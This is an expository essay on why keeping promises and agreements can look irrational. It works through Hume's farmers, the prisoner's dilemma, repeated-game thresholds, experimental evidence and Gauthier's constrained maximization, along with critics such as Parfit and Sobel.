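# Precommitment and policy-level arguments for keeping promises and agreements

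## Why keeping one's word can look irrational

A commitment is a promise, agreement, pledge or threat about what one will do later. Philosophers have written about commitments since antiquity, and game theorists took up the subject in the twentieth century, because much human cooperation depends on them. Buyers pay before the goods arrive, employees work before payday, and governments scrap weapons because of a treaty. In each case one party relies on another to act later, when doing so may no longer be in the other's interest. If people reconsider each commitment when it falls due, and keep it only if that looks best at the time, others have little reason to rely on them. A line of argument from Thomas Hobbes in 1651 to recent decision theory therefore holds that one does better by being a person who keeps commitments, or by choosing in advance a policy of keeping them, though every version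 of the argument has critics.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), imagined two farmers, here called Ann and Ben, who each need help with the harvest. Ann's corn is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would be better off if Ben worked in Ann's field today and Ann worked in his tomorrow. But neither feels any affection for the other, and by tomorrow Ann will have her harvest in the barn, so she would gain nothing by working a day for Ben. Ben can see this coming, so he stays at home. Ann then does the same, and both lose their harvests, as Hume put it, "for want of mutual confidence and security".

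Neither farmer is mistaken about the facts, and both want the exchange. Ann would welcome a way to guarantee today that she will work tomorrow, because she loses a harvest by being free to change her mind.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties choose at once. Each does better by defecting (failing to do one's part) whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times. Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners, in which a prosecutor offers each of two isolated suspects freedom if he confesses and the other stays silent.

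Suppose Ann's and Ben's fields ripen on the same day, and each farmer must decide at dawn, without seeing what the other does, whether to send a hired hand to help the other. Each farmer values getting help without giving it at 5, both helping at 3, neither helping at 1, and giving help without getting it at 0.

| | Ben helps | Ben does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | Ann 3, Ben 3 | Ann 0, Ben 5 |
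| **Ann does not help** | Ann 5, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben helps, Ann gets 3 by helping and 5 by not helping. If Ben does not help, she gets 0 by helping and 1 by not helping. She does better by not helping whatever Ben does, so game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating. Ben's payoffs match hers, so he reaches the same conclusion, and they each get 1 when they could each have had 3. This result depends only on the order of the four payoffs, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only his or her own payoffs for the argument to work.

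The outcome is the same when Ben and Ann choose on different days, but for a different reason. If Ben has already helped, Ann gets 3 by helping him in return and 5 by not doing so, so she takes the 5. Ben foresees this the evening before and stays at home, since helping would leave him with 0 and staying at home gives him 1. In this version he has no wish to cheat. He would gladly help if he could count on Ann to repay him, because he would then get 3. The only obstacle is the choice Ann would make later, and it hurts her as much as him, since she too ends with 1 instead of 3.

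Ann's promise does not by itself change these figures. If she promises today to help tomorrow, she will still face a choice between 3 and 5 tomorrow. Her promise makes a difference only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the 2 points she gains by letting Ben down, or if she decides in some way other than comparing 3 with 5 on the day.

### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's sensible knave

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole make the case against keeping one's word. The Foole admits that covenants (binding agreements) exist and that people call it injustice to break them, but he questions whether injustice is always unreasonable. He argues that each person is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it serves those ends, especially when the prize is so large that no one could then punish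 him. His example is a man who gains a kingdom by unjust violence.

Hobbes begins his reply by setting aside agreements where neither side has yet performed and no authority stands over them. He thinks a reasonable suspicion voids these, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the passage. The Foole's case is the one where the other party has already performed, as Ben has after his day in Ann's field, or where some power can compel performance. Hobbes says breaking faith there is against reason. Without a common power to keep the peace, each person depends on confederates for defense, and a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in such a group only through its members' mistake. He cannot reasonably count on such mistakes, and even if he is lucky, the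 act was unwise because it foreseeably tended to his ruin.

Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Hobbes's answer as political, since Hobbes did not trust people to keep their covenants and looked to a powerful sovereign to make them do so. That is fair to the chapter as a whole, which calls for a punishment greater than the benefit of the breach (for Ann, anything over 2 points), but the argument about confederates applies where there is no sovereign. The weakness of that argument is that Hobbes treats every breach as a declaration of the breaker's principle, even though others learn nothing from a breach they don't notice. His reply works against someone who is likely to be found out, but much less well against someone who breaks agreements secretly and selectively.

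In the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who grants that society could not subsist without justice and that honesty is generally the best policy. The knave therefore "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He cheats only when it will add to his fortune without considerably harming the trust he too depends on.

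Hume confessed that a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will have trouble finding one that satisfies him, but he offered some considerations. He wrote that honest people value a clear conscience and feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh. Knaves who mean to cheat in moderation sooner or later give in to a stronger temptation and lose everyone's trust. Even a knave who is never found out has given up a character he could himself respect for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Only the point about temptation relies on the knave's own concern for profit. It assumes that people misjudge their self-control, and a careful knave may think that he is an exception. The other considerations will persuade people who already care about being honest.

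### Agents who are not selfish

Unselfish people can face the same problem. Suppose that Ann wants money for a hospital and Ben wants it for a school, and that each has agreed to spend a day raising funds for the other's cause. If their payoffs are ordered as before, the same reasoning applies, though neither wants any money personally. The dilemma in its strict form cannot arise between people whose common purpose leads them to rank the outcomes identically, because the outcome in which Ann alone defects must be the best for her and the worst for Ben. But people who share a purpose can still disagree about what will serve it, and that is enough to bring the dilemma back.

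A person who aims at the best result for everyone also faces this difficulty. Act consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall results. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman, 2020) sets out the most persistent objection to this view, which W. D. Ross pressed in 1930. If keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, with A's disappointment and any damage to the general practice of promising already counted, the act consequentialist has to break it. Ross held that common-sense morality permits a breach only for a much larger gain. He later added a case in which there is no disappointment to count. B promises a dying man to pass the man's property to C, who knows nothing of the promise, but D would make better use of it.

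Some consequentialists accept the verdict. Peter Singer thinks it is enough to have a habit of keeping promises, which gives way when breaking one would clearly do more good. Henry Sidgwick thought that people gain so much from being able to rely on one another that in ordinary cases hardly any advantage could justify breaking a promise. Alastair Norcross doubts the examples, since it is hard to describe in detail a case where breaking the promise is both obviously better and obviously wrong. Liberman tries to describe one in which a passenger on a stranded plane promises a stranger in the next seat to write a one-star review of the airline. The stranger will never check, and the review would change nothing. She thinks the passenger still has a weak obligation to write it, but grants that intuitions may be unclear when so little is at stake.

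Whatever one concludes about these cases, they bear on trust. If a dying man knows that B will do whatever B judges best when the time comes, he has B's judgment instead of a promise, and he may prefer to leave his property with someone else. Ben has the same problem even if Ann wants what is best for everyone, because he needs to know what she will do tomorrow, and what is best for everyone may not include helping with his harvest.

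### Three reasons to keep a promise

Suppose now that Ann promised to help Ben, and he has worked all day in her field. She has sold the farm and moves abroad next week, and she will never again deal with Ben or anyone he knows. People might give her several quite different reasons to help him before she leaves, and they often fail to distinguish between them.

*Fear of the consequences* is Ann's concern about what will happen to her if she breaks her word and others find out. Hume's account of promising starts with this concern. He wrote that whoever uses the words "I promise" "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure". In his account, self-interest is the first obligation to keep a promise, and moral feeling is added later. If Ann and Ben expected to be neighbors for thirty more harvests, this might be all the reason she needed, but with the ship waiting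 it gives her almost no reason to keep her word.

*The value of being an agent who keeps promises* answers a question that arises before Ben decides whether to come: what sort of person, or what rule of conduct, would serve Ann best? If he had thought she would break a promise whenever she safely could, he would have stayed at home and she would have had no harvest. Hobbes had already distinguished a person's acts from the will behind them, and held that a man who refrains from wrong only out of fear is still unrighteous, because he is guided by his apparent benefit. The philosopher David Gauthier later argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others of the same kind, and rational to act accordingly. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why it should still be rational to act that way once the disposition has brought its benefit, as it has for Ann now that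 her corn is in.

On the view that a promise creates *a duty to the promisee*, Ann owes it to Ben to keep her promise because she gave him her word, whether or not anyone finds out and whatever sort of person it pays to be. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the promisee as gaining temporary authority over what the promisor does in the matter. This explains why Ben can release Ann from her promise and the rest of the village cannot. Hobbes similarly argued that if a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant does not, the stranger loses the money, but the servant has wronged the master, to whom he had bound himself. Philosophers disagree about where the duty comes from. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts those who derive it from the rules of a social practice with those who see a breach as a direct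 wrong to the person whose expectations it disappoints.

A game theorist may object that if Ann cares about her duty, her payoffs should reflect that. Lowering her payoff for letting Ben down from 5 to 2 means she no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. This is a correct way to record her preferences, but it doesn't help Ann decide whether she ought to give her duty that weight, or help Ben find out whether she does.

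### Promises, threats, pledges, contracts and precommitments

These reasons do not apply equally to every commitment. To promise is to tell a particular person that one will do something, normally something that person wants, and to give them a claim to it. Hume distinguished a promise from a resolution, which expresses a present intention and creates no obligation. To threaten is to tell someone that one will do something unwelcome unless they comply. The target would gladly see the threat dropped, so nobody is obligated to the target to carry it out, though one may still have reason to do so to protect one's reputation or to be the kind of agent whose threats people believe.

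A pledge by a company or government is a public statement of what it will do, often addressed to no one in particular. Those who make a pledge may mean it as seriously as any promise, but it can be unclear who has a claim on them, and therefore who could release them. A contract is an agreement that the law will enforce. A court can impose consequences for a breach, which Ann and Ben's bargain lacked.

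Precommitment means taking a step now that settles a later choice or makes it harder to change. A man who hands over his car keys before he starts drinking has precommitted without promising anything. Ann could leave a plow worth 3 points to her with Ben, which he keeps if she doesn't turn up. Staying home would then bring her 2 points (5 less 3) and helping would bring her 3, so Ben could safely go first. Signing a contract is partly a precommitment of this kind. On Hume's account, so is a promise, because the speaker stakes a reputation on it, but that stake is worth only as much as the speaker's future dealings.

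Anyone facing a commitment has to ask how far concern for reputation alone will lead people to keep their word, whether to become a person who keeps agreements or to fix a policy in advance, and whether others can tell that they have done so. They also have to ask whether the case at hand is a real exception, whether some commitments are better not made, and when a change of circumstances releases them. These questions arise for people who judge an AI company's safety pledge or write one that competitors could keep, for employees considering an agreement, and for AI safety organizations that make agreements with one another.

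## How much reputation alone will secure

Hume's farmers lose their harvests partly because the story covers only one season. Neighbors usually deal with each other again, and a farmer who lets the other down this year may suffer for it in every later one. Game theorists call a series of such choices between the same parties a repeated game. Some arithmetic shows when later dealings alone make it worthwhile to keep an agreement, so that the parties need neither a court nor a good opinion of each other's character.

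### The weight of the next round

Ann's and Ben's fields now ripen together every year, and the payoffs are still 5 for letting the other down (T), 3 when both help (R) and 1 when neither does (P). Suppose Ben helps every year until Ann fails to, and then never helps her again.

The importance of later years depends on their weight *w*, the value today of a point due next year, which is between 0 and 1. Impatience lowers *w*, and so does any chance that the two people will no longer be dealing with each other next year. If Ann counts a point next year as 0.95 of a point now, and thinks it 90 percent likely that both of them will still be farming, *w* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

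If Ann always helps, she gets 3 every year, which is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). If she lets Ben down today she gets 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Helping is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Ann gains 2 points once from the breach (T − R) but loses 2 points in every later year (R − P). The later years together count *w*/(1 − *w*) times as much as this one. At a weight of 0.9 that is nine times, so she would give up 18 points to get 2, but at a weight of 0.3 she would give up less than 1. Ben has no harsher threat that would lower the threshold, because Ann can always get at least 1 by keeping her hired hand at home.

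If other people would hear of the breach, their reactions count too. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, emphasizes that the scope for cooperation in a large group depends on what its members know and which punishments they can use. Suppose Ann has the same arrangement with two other neighbors, and all three would drop her if she let any of them down. Letting Ben down would cost her 6 points a year, and a weight of 0.25 would be enough to deter her. But if she can let all three down on the same morning, she gains 6, and the threshold returns to 0.5.

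Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the condition in a laboratory. Pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma for money, and a public roll of a die decided after each round whether they would play another. Cooperating together paid 65 points in the first game and 75 in the second, defecting together paid 35 and 45, and defecting on a cooperator paid 100 in both. By the formula, cooperation requires a weight on the future of about 0.54 in the first game and about 0.45 in the second. When the chance of another round was one half, both players cooperated in under 3 percent of cases in the first game and almost 19 percent in the second.

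So the threshold matters, but meeting it is far from enough, since most pairs failed to cooperate even in the favorable game. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such experiments with 2,415 participants and likewise found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating remained attractive despite real doubt about what the other player would do. People also cooperated less when the payoff for helping without getting help was worse, even though that payoff does not appear in the formula. The chance of continuation had a larger effect as players gained experience. When it was near 0.9, they estimated first-round cooperation at 62 percent in a player's first game and 81 percent by the fifteenth.

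### Many possible bargains, and many ways to retaliate

The folk theorem explains why the condition cannot predict what people will do. It holds that if the parties care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. James Friedman showed in 1971 that a threat to return permanently to mutual defection supports many such outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that for two players the full result holds even when they value the future somewhat less than the present and each must have reason to carry out the punishments.

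For Ann and Ben, this covers any arrangement that gives each an average above 1. At a weight of 0.9, it includes a bargain in which Ben helps every year and Ann only every other year, so she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. An arrangement in which neither ever helps is also stable, whatever the weight. Long-term self-interest can sustain an agreement once the parties expect each other to keep it, but it doesn't determine which agreement they make or create that expectation.

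Ben's rule of never forgiving is also dangerous, because a single mistake would end the arrangement for good. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for a better rule by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. Fourteen submitted programs and one that chose at random played matches of 200 rounds, with the same payoffs as Ann and Ben. The highest total score went to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, whose designers did not know how long each match would last. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand.

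Later work supports the advice to be nice better than it supports tit-for-tat. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the scores of the first tournament to test all 756,756 ways of splitting the programs into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these contests and another program won 30 percent, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times using its surviving code. Tit-for-tat came first in 63 percent of the runs. They found that the field had suited it, because many entrants knew the earlier result and had designed programs to cooperate with programs like it. When they gave every move a 1 percent chance of going wrong, average cooperation fell from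 75 to 65 percent and several rivals overtook tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of the 176-program tournament in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Errors are common in real agreements, and a late delivery may be a deliberate breach or an accident. Someone who relies on reputation therefore needs a way to tell the two apart, or enough forgiveness for the relationship to survive a misunderstanding.

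### Hidden breaches and unusual stakes

So far Ben has noticed every breach. Suppose instead that Ann can send a careless worker who spoils some of the grain, and that Ben will often blame the weather. Ann still gains 2 points, but she loses 2 points in every later year only if Ben notices, which happens with probability *m*. Helping properly is at least as good for her when 2 ≤ *m* × 2*w*/(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *m*). With other payoffs the threshold for *w* is (T − R)/((T − R) + *m*(R − P)).

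A single round with far larger stakes similarly weakens the deterrent. If a rich buyer makes this year's harvest worth *k* times the usual one, Ann gains 2*k* points by breaching, while the later years are worth the same as before. At a weight of 0.9 she can lose at most 18 points, so breaching benefits her overall once *k* is above nine. If Ben might not notice, a smaller *k* is enough.

| Chance that Ben notices | Weight needed at the usual stakes | Multiple of the usual stakes above which a breach pays, at a weight of 0.9 |
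|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

In the last row, a breach is worthwhile even when the stakes are slightly lower than usual. So if a partner behaved well for twenty ordinary years only out of concern for reputation, that record is little evidence of how they will behave in a year worth ten times as much, or in matters that nobody checks.

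The parties can sometimes repair the arrangement by paying for inspections, which raise *m*, or by splitting a large exchange into parts, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends when the end of the dealings is uncertain. If a harvest were worth twenty times the usual one, Ann would gain 40 points from a breach and lose 18. If it were split into four installments, each worth five times the usual harvest, no single breach would gain her more than 10, provided Ben can check each installment before he goes on to the next.

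### When everyone knows which round is last

If both farmers know they will sell up after ten harvests, neither has anything to lose by refusing to help in the tenth, so each takes the 5 if the other helps. Nothing done in the ninth year can then affect the tenth, so the same reasoning applies to the ninth, and so on back to the first. They end with 10 points each, when steady cooperation would have given them 30 each. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

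People do not behave like this, at least for most of the game, and Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, offered an explanation that keeps both players self-interested. Suppose Ann is self-interested, but Ben thinks there is a small chance, *q*, that she simply plays tit-for-tat by nature. If she ever fails to help in the round after he has helped, he will know she is self-interested, and neither will help again. While many rounds remain, she does better by acting like a tit-for-tat player. With Ann's and Ben's payoffs, their proof implies that she will certainly do so as long as more than 2 + 6/*q* rounds remain. If *q* is 10 percent, she will do so until 62 rounds remain, whether the game has a hundred rounds or ten thousand. Kreps and colleagues note that the bound is loose, and that the end-game may be much shorter.

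In a variant, Ben knows that Ann is selfish, but she isn't sure that he knows. She keeps pretending to be unselfish in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits too. They can cooperate for years although neither believes the other has good character.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model and found that it predicted behavior well. But experimenters long disagreed about what happens when people play one finite game after another. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker saw defection start earlier with practice, as backward induction suggests, while Andreoni and Miller saw it start later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five experiments with 340 participants, ran a new one, and found two opposing effects of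 practice. Beginners switch back and forth, then learn to cooperate until a chosen round and defect afterward, which at first reduces early defection. Once they play this way, they gradually start defecting earlier, but so slowly that a laboratory session ends long before cooperation disappears. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had similarly found in simulations that partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before other strategies exploited and eliminated it.

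In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays, with anonymous partners who changed after every game. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in each game. This shift then stopped because 36 players, almost 40 percent, kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, including in the last round. These 36 earned less than the rest from the second day on, but there were enough of them that the selfish majority earned more by cooperating for most of each game. The 36 could hardly have been seeking a reputation, since no partner could recognize them in the next game.

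### Races with a decisive stage

In some rivalries one stage settles most of what matters, as when the first firm to finish a product takes the market. Such a stage combines the weaknesses above. Its stakes are large, the winner cares less about later dealings with the losers, and the others may discover secret preparations too late to respond. At a weight of 0.9, a stage with five times the usual stakes would still be safe, because a breach would gain 10 and lose 18 in later dealings. If winning would cut the weight of later dealings to 0.5, the same breach would lose only 2.

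An expected breakdown at the decisive stage can also undermine cooperation earlier. If everyone expects rivals to break their agreements at that stage regardless of their record, a good record brings no benefit there. Suppose each ordinary stage carries a weight of 0.9. If the chance that the next stage is decisive is one in ten, the effective weight on continued cooperation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and agreements hold. If the chance is one in two, the weight is 0.45, which is below the threshold. Rivals may therefore keep their agreements for years and begin to break them when they think the decisive stage is near. Uncertainty about the timing helps. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. This helps less when the parties can see the decisive stage coming.

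### Being reliable and looking reliable

In all these calculations, Ann loses by a breach only if somebody finds out and can still do something about it. Self-interest over time therefore gives her a reason to keep the promises that others can check, and an equally good reason to make the rest harder to check. At a weight of 0.9, she would give up as many as 2 points for a way of letting Ben down that he could never discover. Such a person is Hume's sensible knave, and *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) precisely describes this type as a conditional cooperator who defects only when doing so will not make others less likely to cooperate.

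Some philosophers think that repeated dealings can nevertheless get people to keep most of their agreements. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how people acquire a disposition to keep agreements. He proposes that they keep them because repeated interaction creates social conventions, which also spread information about who can be trusted. Where information spreads easily and people expect to keep meeting, this is a plausible account of much honest behavior, and it assumes less about human nature than Gauthier's does. But later dealings give Ann no reason to help Ben in her last week before she moves abroad, and Gauthier's argument from dispositions is meant to cover such cases.

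## Choosing a disposition instead of an act: Gauthier's constrained maximization

Gauthier thought that Ann could have a reason to help Ben even in her last week, one that did not depend on sympathy or on a belief that promises bind. When he gave his Stanford lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* in 1983, he had been working for almost twenty years on a theory of morality as an agreement among rational people. He published the theory in 1986 as *Morals by Agreement*, and its sixth chapter is his answer to Hobbes's Foole. There he first asks which disposition, or settled way of choosing, would serve Ann best, and then what she should do when Ben's corn is ripe.

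Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always takes the act with the best expected result by her own aims, so she breaks an agreement whenever she expects to do better by breaking it. A *constrained maximizer* keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and behaves like a straightforward maximizer with everyone else. Neither has to be selfish, because their aims can be of any kind.

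### The argument

Gauthier's reasoning has four steps.

1. Ann can compare dispositions in the same way as acts, by asking how well she would do with each.
2. Other people respond to her disposition. Ben decides whether to come today by what he thinks she will do tomorrow.
3. People who can recognize a constrained maximizer will make agreements with her that they would refuse to make with a straightforward maximizer. She therefore does better, and her disposition is the rational one to have.
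4. If a disposition to choose is rational, the choices that express it are rational too.

Gauthier concludes that it is rational for Ann to help Ben, although she would get 3 by helping and 5 by staying at home. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, quotes Gauthier's remark that the choice of a disposition is "a heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition be the one that best serves a person's aims. Gauthier did not think that people literally make this choice.

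Suppose for now that everyone can see everyone else's disposition perfectly. Ann's results then depend on the two dispositions as follows.

| Ann's disposition | Ben is a constrained maximizer | Ben is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 1 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 1 | 1 |

The payoff of 5 that tempts Ann on the day is not in this table, because Ben never helps someone he can see will let him down. Whatever Ben's disposition, Ann does at least as well by being a constrained maximizer as by not being one, and she does better if he is one too.

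A defender of straightforward maximization could argue that Ann should choose that disposition because she gets 5 instead of 3 if Ben helps and loses nothing if he doesn't. Gauthier rejected this argument because it assumes that Ben is equally likely to help whichever disposition Ann has. That would be true only if he could not tell which one she had.

Gauthier granted that constrained maximization would not benefit Ann in "a world of Fooles", where she would meet nobody to cooperate with. He showed that it is better when enough people have the disposition and recognize it well enough, and he judged informally how far real people meet those conditions. As Sugden points out, he did not prove it better in every population.

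### When a constrained maximizer cooperates

Gauthier's definition uses a joint strategy, a plan that gives each party a part to play. A constrained maximizer is prepared to do her part if everyone following the plan would give her at least what she would get if everyone went their own way, and nearly as much as a fair bargain would give her. She does her part only if, given what she expects the others to do, she expects to get more than she would if everyone went their own way. Gauthier measured fairness by how much each party concedes, as a share of the most it could hope to gain from the agreement. In a fair bargain, the largest of these shares is as small as possible.

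Ann's and Ben's positions are alike, so a plan of mutual help is fair. If Ann is sure that Ben will help, she expects 3 and helps. If she is sure that he won't, she expects 0 from helping and stays at home. If she thinks he will help with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* from helping, and she helps when *p* is above one third. Others therefore can't knowingly exploit her, and she can turn down a bargain that gives her much less than her fair share.

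But once these conditions hold, she does not ask whether she could get 5 by cheating. This distinguishes her from the farmers who cooperate only for the sake of later harvests. In a harvest everyone knows is the last, a straightforward maximizer will stay home, while a constrained maximizer who expects her neighbor to help will help too, as the 36 steadfast players in the twenty-day experiment did.

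### Does a rational disposition make the act rational?

Many critics grant that a constrained maximizer can do better but reject the fourth step. The best-known version of this criticism is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit was not writing about Gauthier directly, but Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, points out that Parfit considers an identical charge against a slightly different theory, on which the rational act is the one that makes one's own life go best. Parfit concedes that people who live by this theory may do worse by its own standard, because others refuse to make agreements with them, but he does not think this counts against the theory. It can be rational for Ann to acquire a disposition to help, if that gets her harvest in, and irrational for her to act on it after Ben has done his work. These judgments are consistent because acquiring a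 disposition and acting on it are different acts with different results.

Parfit also gave examples where the fourth step seems plainly false. In one, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. The man acts irrationally under the drug's influence, even though it was rational to take it.

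Gauthier could answer that this father benefits because he has stopped reasoning, whereas Ann would benefit from the way she reasons. He insisted that his argument did not appeal to "any weakness or imperfection in the reasoning of the actor". But some beneficial dispositions involve no loss of reason. Suppose a hypnotist pays Ann 100 points to let him give her a tendency to throw her hat in the river whenever she hears a bell. He pays at once and leaves. When the bell rings, Ann finds that she can resist, and it is hard to see why she should throw the hat away.

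The hypnotist's payment depended only on the session, while Ben's help depended on what he expected Ann to do later. This difference supports a narrower principle than Gauthier's, that people have reason to act on a disposition if the benefit came from others correctly expecting them to. Advocates of resolute choice and functional decision theory, discussed next, also give weight to the link between a later choice and what others expected. A follower of Parfit will still object that Ben's work is already done and nothing Ann does now can undo it.

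In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier made a different argument against Parfit's position. He retold Hume's story with himself as the farmer whose corn ripens first and who will retire to Florida after the harvest. Gauthier is a poor liar and his neighbor is a good judge of sincerity, so he will get help only if he can sincerely assure the neighbor that he will return it. But he cannot sincerely assure anyone that he will do something if he expects to act rationally and to have sufficient reason not to do it. If he accepts Parfit's theory, he must either harvest alone or somehow first convince himself of something the theory implies is false.

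Gauthier rejected the reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. A weak back limits what a farmer can do, but rationality doesn't, because a rational person chooses among all the acts open to her. He found it "surprising and troubling" that someone who successfully acted on her reasons would have to expect to do worse by her own aim.

This makes Parfit's position uncomfortable but does not refute it, because a theory may be true even if people would do better not to believe it. Darwall traces the disagreement to different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life go well, and judges acts, dispositions and beliefs separately by how well each serves it. Similarly, a consequentialist may think an act right even though a good person would be disposed not to do it. Gauthier's fourth step makes sense if one starts from an idea of what a rational person is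 like and derives from it which acts are rational. But he had called constrained maximization rational because it benefits the agent, and by that standard Ann does better to break her word, getting 5 instead of 3. Darwall sees a tension here and sketches an alternative inspired by Kant, in which the principles of rational conduct are those that would guide an ideally self-determining person.

Gauthier's argument has a further gap when the parties have never spoken. If they could not negotiate, he asks them to carry out the plan they would have agreed on if they could have made binding contracts. Even if it is rational to keep agreements one has made, it does not follow that it is rational to keep agreements one would have made. A person would have agreed to very different things in different imaginary circumstances, and someone who is indifferent to fairness may ask why the agreement Gauthier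 imagines should bind her. This problem does not affect Ann, who gave her word, but it weakens his attempt to derive morality as a whole from the argument.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier never settles what a constraining disposition is. It might be a mechanism, such as a compulsion or an unbreakable habit, that makes Ann help even though she would rather stay at home. In that case she does not help voluntarily. She has a good reason to want the mechanism to be permanent, since Ben would otherwise expect her to switch it off once he had done his work. But that only explains why she was glad to acquire it. If she found tomorrow that she could escape it, the reasoning that led her to acquire it would lead her to get rid of it. At best, it was rational for her to acquire a mechanism that makes her act irrationally.

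The other possibility is that Ann changes her preferences. Suppose she comes to value keeping agreements with like-minded people for its own sake, and that this is worth 3 points to her. Helping Ben is then worth 6 and staying at home 5, so she helps willingly. She does not want to get rid of the new preference, because judged by her present preferences she would be worse off without it. MacIntosh favors this interpretation, and it removes the puzzle about why she should help after Ben has finished.

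It also removes the constraint. Ann is now a straightforward maximizer with unusual preferences, whereas Gauthier denied that his view was "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". He expected a good upbringing to make people feel guilty about cheating, but did not want his argument to depend on such feelings. Anyone persuaded by MacIntosh has to accept that the argument gives Ann a reason to become someone who cares about keeping her word, but no reason to help Ben if she has not become one by the time his corn is ripe.

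### Cases the rule handles badly

Two constrained maximizers who know each other's dispositions perfectly may still be unable to decide what to do. If Ann will help if she expects Ben to, and Ben will help if he expects Ann to, it is consistent for both to help and for neither to. Sugden discusses a similar problem in which two footballers must each choose a direction at the same moment, without speaking. They have a 10 percent chance of a goal if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance if they go different ways. Obviously both should go right, but each has a reason to do so only if he expects the other to.

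Sugden answers that they should ask "What should we do?" and then each do his part. Gauthier had rejected this reasoning for the footballers' game, although his constrained maximizer reasons in much the same way when she treats her act as part of a joint plan. Sugden recommends it in both cases. An explicit agreement also helps, because two farmers who have shaken hands on a plan know which of the two outcomes they are both aiming for.

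With more than two parties, constrained maximization may not be the best disposition even when everyone's disposition is visible. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes a three-person prisoner's dilemma in which two constrained maximizers cooperate although the third person, a straightforward maximizer, defects. The two get 3 each. They would get 2 each if all three defected, and either of them would get only 1 by cooperating alone. If one of them became a straightforward maximizer, the other would stop cooperating too, and both would get 2. Each therefore does better by remaining a constrained maximizer.

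The third person does better by not joining them, because the other two cooperate anyway and defecting brings him more whatever they do. Gauthier had claimed that an arrangement that fails to exclude straightforward maximizers becomes ineffective and leaves no benefits to share, but Sobel's case is a counterexample. Gauthier could reply that the other two should reject a plan so unfair to them, but if they cannot shut the third person out, they each lose a point by rejecting it. So whether constrained maximization is advantageous in a group depends partly on whether one's own defection would cause the arrangement to collapse.

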